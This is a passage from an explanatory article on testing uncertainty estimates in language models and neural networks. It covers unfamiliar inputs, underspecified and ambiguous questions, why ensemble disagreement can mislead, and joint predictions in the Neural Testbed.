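The next check is whether uncertainty rises on inputs unlike the training data. Ovadia and colleagues tested this with posts from discussion groups that the model hadn't been trained on. If a language model's training text is secret, a tester can ask it about events after the training data ends, or about people who don't exist. AUROC then measures how well the uncertainty estimate separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, instead of wrong answers from right ones.

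A measure that detects unusual inputs well may still miss ordinary mistakes. In Malinin and Gales's translation tests, disagreement was better than total entropy at detecting sentences in the wrong language, but worse at detecting poor translations of normal sentences.

Questions that can't be answered as worded are a harder test, because they look familiar. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Nakov, Panov and colleagues, 2026) removed a necessary detail from each of 539 factual questions, producing questions like "When was that building constructed?" The right response is to ask which building, but five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, asked for the missing detail at most 3.5% of the time. They usually chose one interpretation and answered confidently, and their uncertainty was lower than on ordinary questions they got wrong.

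The prompt's instruction to provide "only the answer" probably contributed to this. But the low uncertainty is still a problem for anyone relying on the measures. When the researchers mixed these questions with answerable ones, semantic entropy's average rejection ratio fell from 0.59 to 0.44, and the other 15 methods all got worse too.

### Adding training data

Uncertainty from ignorance should shrink as a model learns more about a subject, but uncertainty from chance (aleatoric uncertainty) should not. A tester can check this by training on growing portions of a dataset and plotting both estimates. Monte Carlo dropout with a fixed rate can fail because its estimate of uncertainty from ignorance may not shrink, as Osband showed. The ensembles that Wimmer and colleagues trained failed because their estimate of aleatoric uncertainty shrank too.

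A Bayesian posterior should pass such a test. Ahdritz and colleagues note that it approaches the truth as data accumulate if some setting of the model matches the truth and the posterior is calculated accurately enough. In practice, the first condition is usually hard to verify and the second hard to meet.

Few people can repeat the pretraining of a large language model on different amounts of text, but some facts already appear in text more often than others. Tomov and colleagues found that models were closer to the reference answers on facts that appear more often, so a useful estimate of ignorance should be lower on those facts.

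Uncertainty can shrink without predictions becoming more accurate. If more and more pages repeat the false claim that the Battle of Naseby was in 1643, plausible models will agree more while becoming less accurate. Training might also make a model more confident about everything. To rule this out, the tester can add the same amount of data on an unrelated subject and check the uncertainty about the battle, which should stay roughly the same.

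Another check that needs no right answers is whether a model's confidence is consistent. A model should be at least as confident about where Thomas Fairfax was born as about where the commander of Parliament's army at Naseby was born, because the second question also requires identifying him as Fairfax. Matta and colleagues found that the Qwen model's samples agreed less on the easier version of such questions 31% of the time. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because the standard error of a share estimated from 16 samples can be as high as 0.125. Even a model that always passes this check can be wrong.

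### Questions with several valid answers

All these checks are easier to pass when each question has one right answer. To see what happens when a question has several, Tomov and colleagues built two sets of ambiguous questions, one of 468 and one of 2,553, and estimated how likely each valid answer should be.

They reworded each question to ask for a single answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then searched 65 million English Wikipedia passages for those containing both a keyword from the question and a valid answer. A language model checked whether each passage stated the fact. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They dropped a question if any of its valid answers had no matching passage.

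They tested six models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests. For each question, they drew 30 answers, grouped them by meaning, and calculated the gap from the reference probabilities. The ensemble consisted of the three different models, compared by mutual information. They trained the probes on other questions to predict the gap using each model's activations just before it answered.

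The gap can take any value, so the score is a version of AUROC for continuous quantities. It is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimated uncertainty also has the larger gap. The ranges below cover all the models.

| Measure | Single-answer trivia | 468 ambiguous questions | 2,553 ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
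| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Two-layer probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The ensemble had some of the best scores on trivia but fell to chance on the smaller ambiguous set. Probes did slightly better there, but not well enough to be of much use. Semantic entropy, the probability of the most likely answer and mutual information all scored higher on the larger set, probably because many of its questions have one dominant answer and so are hardly ambiguous. The linear probe did no better on the larger set. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the measures ranked the gaps in the wrong order more than half the time.

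As Gemma 3's size increased from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on trivia but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on the smaller set of ambiguous questions. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model's answers vary mainly when it hasn't learned the answer, while a larger model's also vary because it has learned several valid ones. So a rising score on trivia is no reason to expect a better score on ambiguous questions.

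### How total disagreement can average to the truth

Proposition 3.4 explains why the ensemble fails. It extends to ensembles the researchers' earlier result that one model's distribution cannot reveal its own gap. However high the mutual information is, the truth could equal the averaged prediction, which would then have no gap, as in the earlier case of two models that were certain of opposite results from a fair coin.

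Suppose one model always answers "heat", another always answers "fuel" and a third always answers "oxygen". Their mutual information is log 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three models. The average of their predictions gives each answer a probability of one third, which is less than 0.01 nats from the Wikipedia probabilities. Someone who used the models' disagreement to estimate that distance would distrust an almost perfect prediction.

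This can't happen on a question with one right answer. If the same three models disagreed about the date of a battle and one of them was right, the average would give the right date a probability of one third, and the gap would be 1.10. In general, mutual information is never larger than the entropy of the averaged prediction, and high entropy guarantees a gap when there is only one right answer. High disagreement is therefore a reliable warning on trivia, but not on questions that may have several answers.

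### Objections to the ambiguous-question test

One objection is that Wikipedia counts are only a proxy for the truth. Tomov and colleagues argue that an ideal model would reproduce the frequencies in its training text. When they repeated the counts with two other large text collections, semantic entropy's score for Gemma 3 12B on the smaller set stayed between 0.53 and 0.55, so the result does not depend on the choice of text. But the counts from all three collections measure only how often answers are mentioned, which does not establish that a good answerer should say "heat" 35% of the time.

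The objection is strongest for the instruction-tuned models, whose developers want good answers rather than a copy of the text's frequencies. These models gave the same answer in every sample on most questions, so their entropy was usually zero and there was little to rank. The size of their gaps also depends on the researchers' arbitrary choice to assign a probability of 0.01 to any valid answer missing from the samples. If a model always answers "heat", the gap is about 1.9 nats, but it would be about 3.4 with a probability of 0.001. The base models did not repeat a single answer in this way, yet they scored almost as badly.

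Three models are also a small ensemble, and they differ in quality. Their scores come from only two combinations, one of base models and one of instruction-tuned models. A larger ensemble might rank the gaps somewhat better, but the same three models scored 0.85 on trivia, and Proposition 3.4 applies to ensembles of any size.

The most serious objection is that the test compares model disagreement with something that disagreement is not meant to measure. When three models each put nearly all their probability on a different part of the fire triangle, their disagreement correctly indicates that each model is far from the truth, even though their average is accurate. Someone reading one model's answer therefore needs a different warning from someone reading the pooled prediction. The test is still fair to the many papers that present mutual information as a guide to whether to trust a prediction.

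Later work avoids the Wikipedia counts. For each of their 539 questions, Goloburda and colleagues also wrote a version with several valid answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and accepted any of them. With Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.85 on the single-answer versions and 0.65 on the multiple-answer versions. The AUROC of GPT-4.1's stated confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.63, but these figures are imprecise because the model made only 28 errors on the first set and 44 on the second. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of semantic entropy hardly changed, perhaps because a small model often knows just one of the valid answers and repeats it.

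The problem persists in newer models that reason before answering. Token probabilities are unavailable for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which leaves only measures based on sampled text or stated confidence. All five measures tested had lower rejection ratios on questions with several valid answers. For GPT-5.6, the ratio for stated confidence fell from 0.48 to 0.21.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, report that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, which Tomov and colleagues used as their unambiguous baseline, are ambiguous. To correct for ambiguity, they trained a classifier to predict it and combined its output with the uncertainty measure. For Qwen3 14B on a set with many ambiguous questions, this raised semantic entropy's rejection ratio from 0.42 to 0.51.

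This is encouraging, but using the true ambiguity labels raised the ratio only to 0.47. The researchers suggest that a graded probability is more informative than a yes-or-no label, but the classifier may also have picked up other clues to errors. The researchers chose some settings using the same questions they reported results on, so the gain may be smaller on new questions.

### Predicting ten answers together

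Joint predictions are a fairer test of whether a method represents plausible alternatives, because they distinguish the fair coin from the trick coin. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband and colleagues, 2021) used them to score methods on artificial problems with a known truth. A random neural network assigned each input, a pair of numbers, a probability for each of two classes. Each method trained on between 1 and 1,000 labelled examples, then predicted the labels of new inputs, either one at a time or ten together.

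The table shows the average gap from the truth, so lower is better. The last method draws many networks from an approximate posterior.

| Method | One prediction | Ten joint predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling from the posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

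On single predictions, the first four methods scored almost the same. A plain network treats the ten answers as independent, so its gap for ten is roughly ten times its gap for one. Ordinary ensembles and dropout barely improved on this. Ensembles with *random prior functions*, which add a fixed random network to each trainable member as epinets do, cut the joint gap by a quarter and helped most when there were few training examples. Adding members to ordinary ensembles did not produce the same gain, since they hardly improved beyond ten members.

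The difference matters for decisions. Suppose someone wins a pound for every head and can choose between the two coins on each toss. She should try the trick coin first, because if it lands heads she can keep tossing it and win every time, and if it lands tails she can switch to the fair coin after one loss. Forecasts of a single toss are the same for both coins, so they give her no reason to start with the trick coin. In simulated choices among 1,000 options, methods with better joint predictions lost less reward, while the quality of single predictions was not significantly related to the losses.

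These problems were tiny, with two input numbers in the prediction test, and the networks that generated the truth had the same design as most of the networks being tested. On photographs, ensembles do improve single predictions, as Ovadia and colleagues found. But the ranking on joint predictions stayed much the same when Osband and colleagues changed the generating network's size and type. In *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), the same DeepMind team found that methods with better joint predictions made better choices in several simple reinforcement-learning tasks.

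Real questions have no known generating network, but two independent answers to each question allow a similar check. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of X-rays of bones that may need a cast. Suppose that half of an ensemble's members give "cast" a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05. If the members represent real possibilities, two doctors who read such a scan independently should agree about 90% of the time. If they agree only half the time, the scans themselves are ambiguous, and the ensemble wrongly represents that ambiguity as a lack of knowledge.
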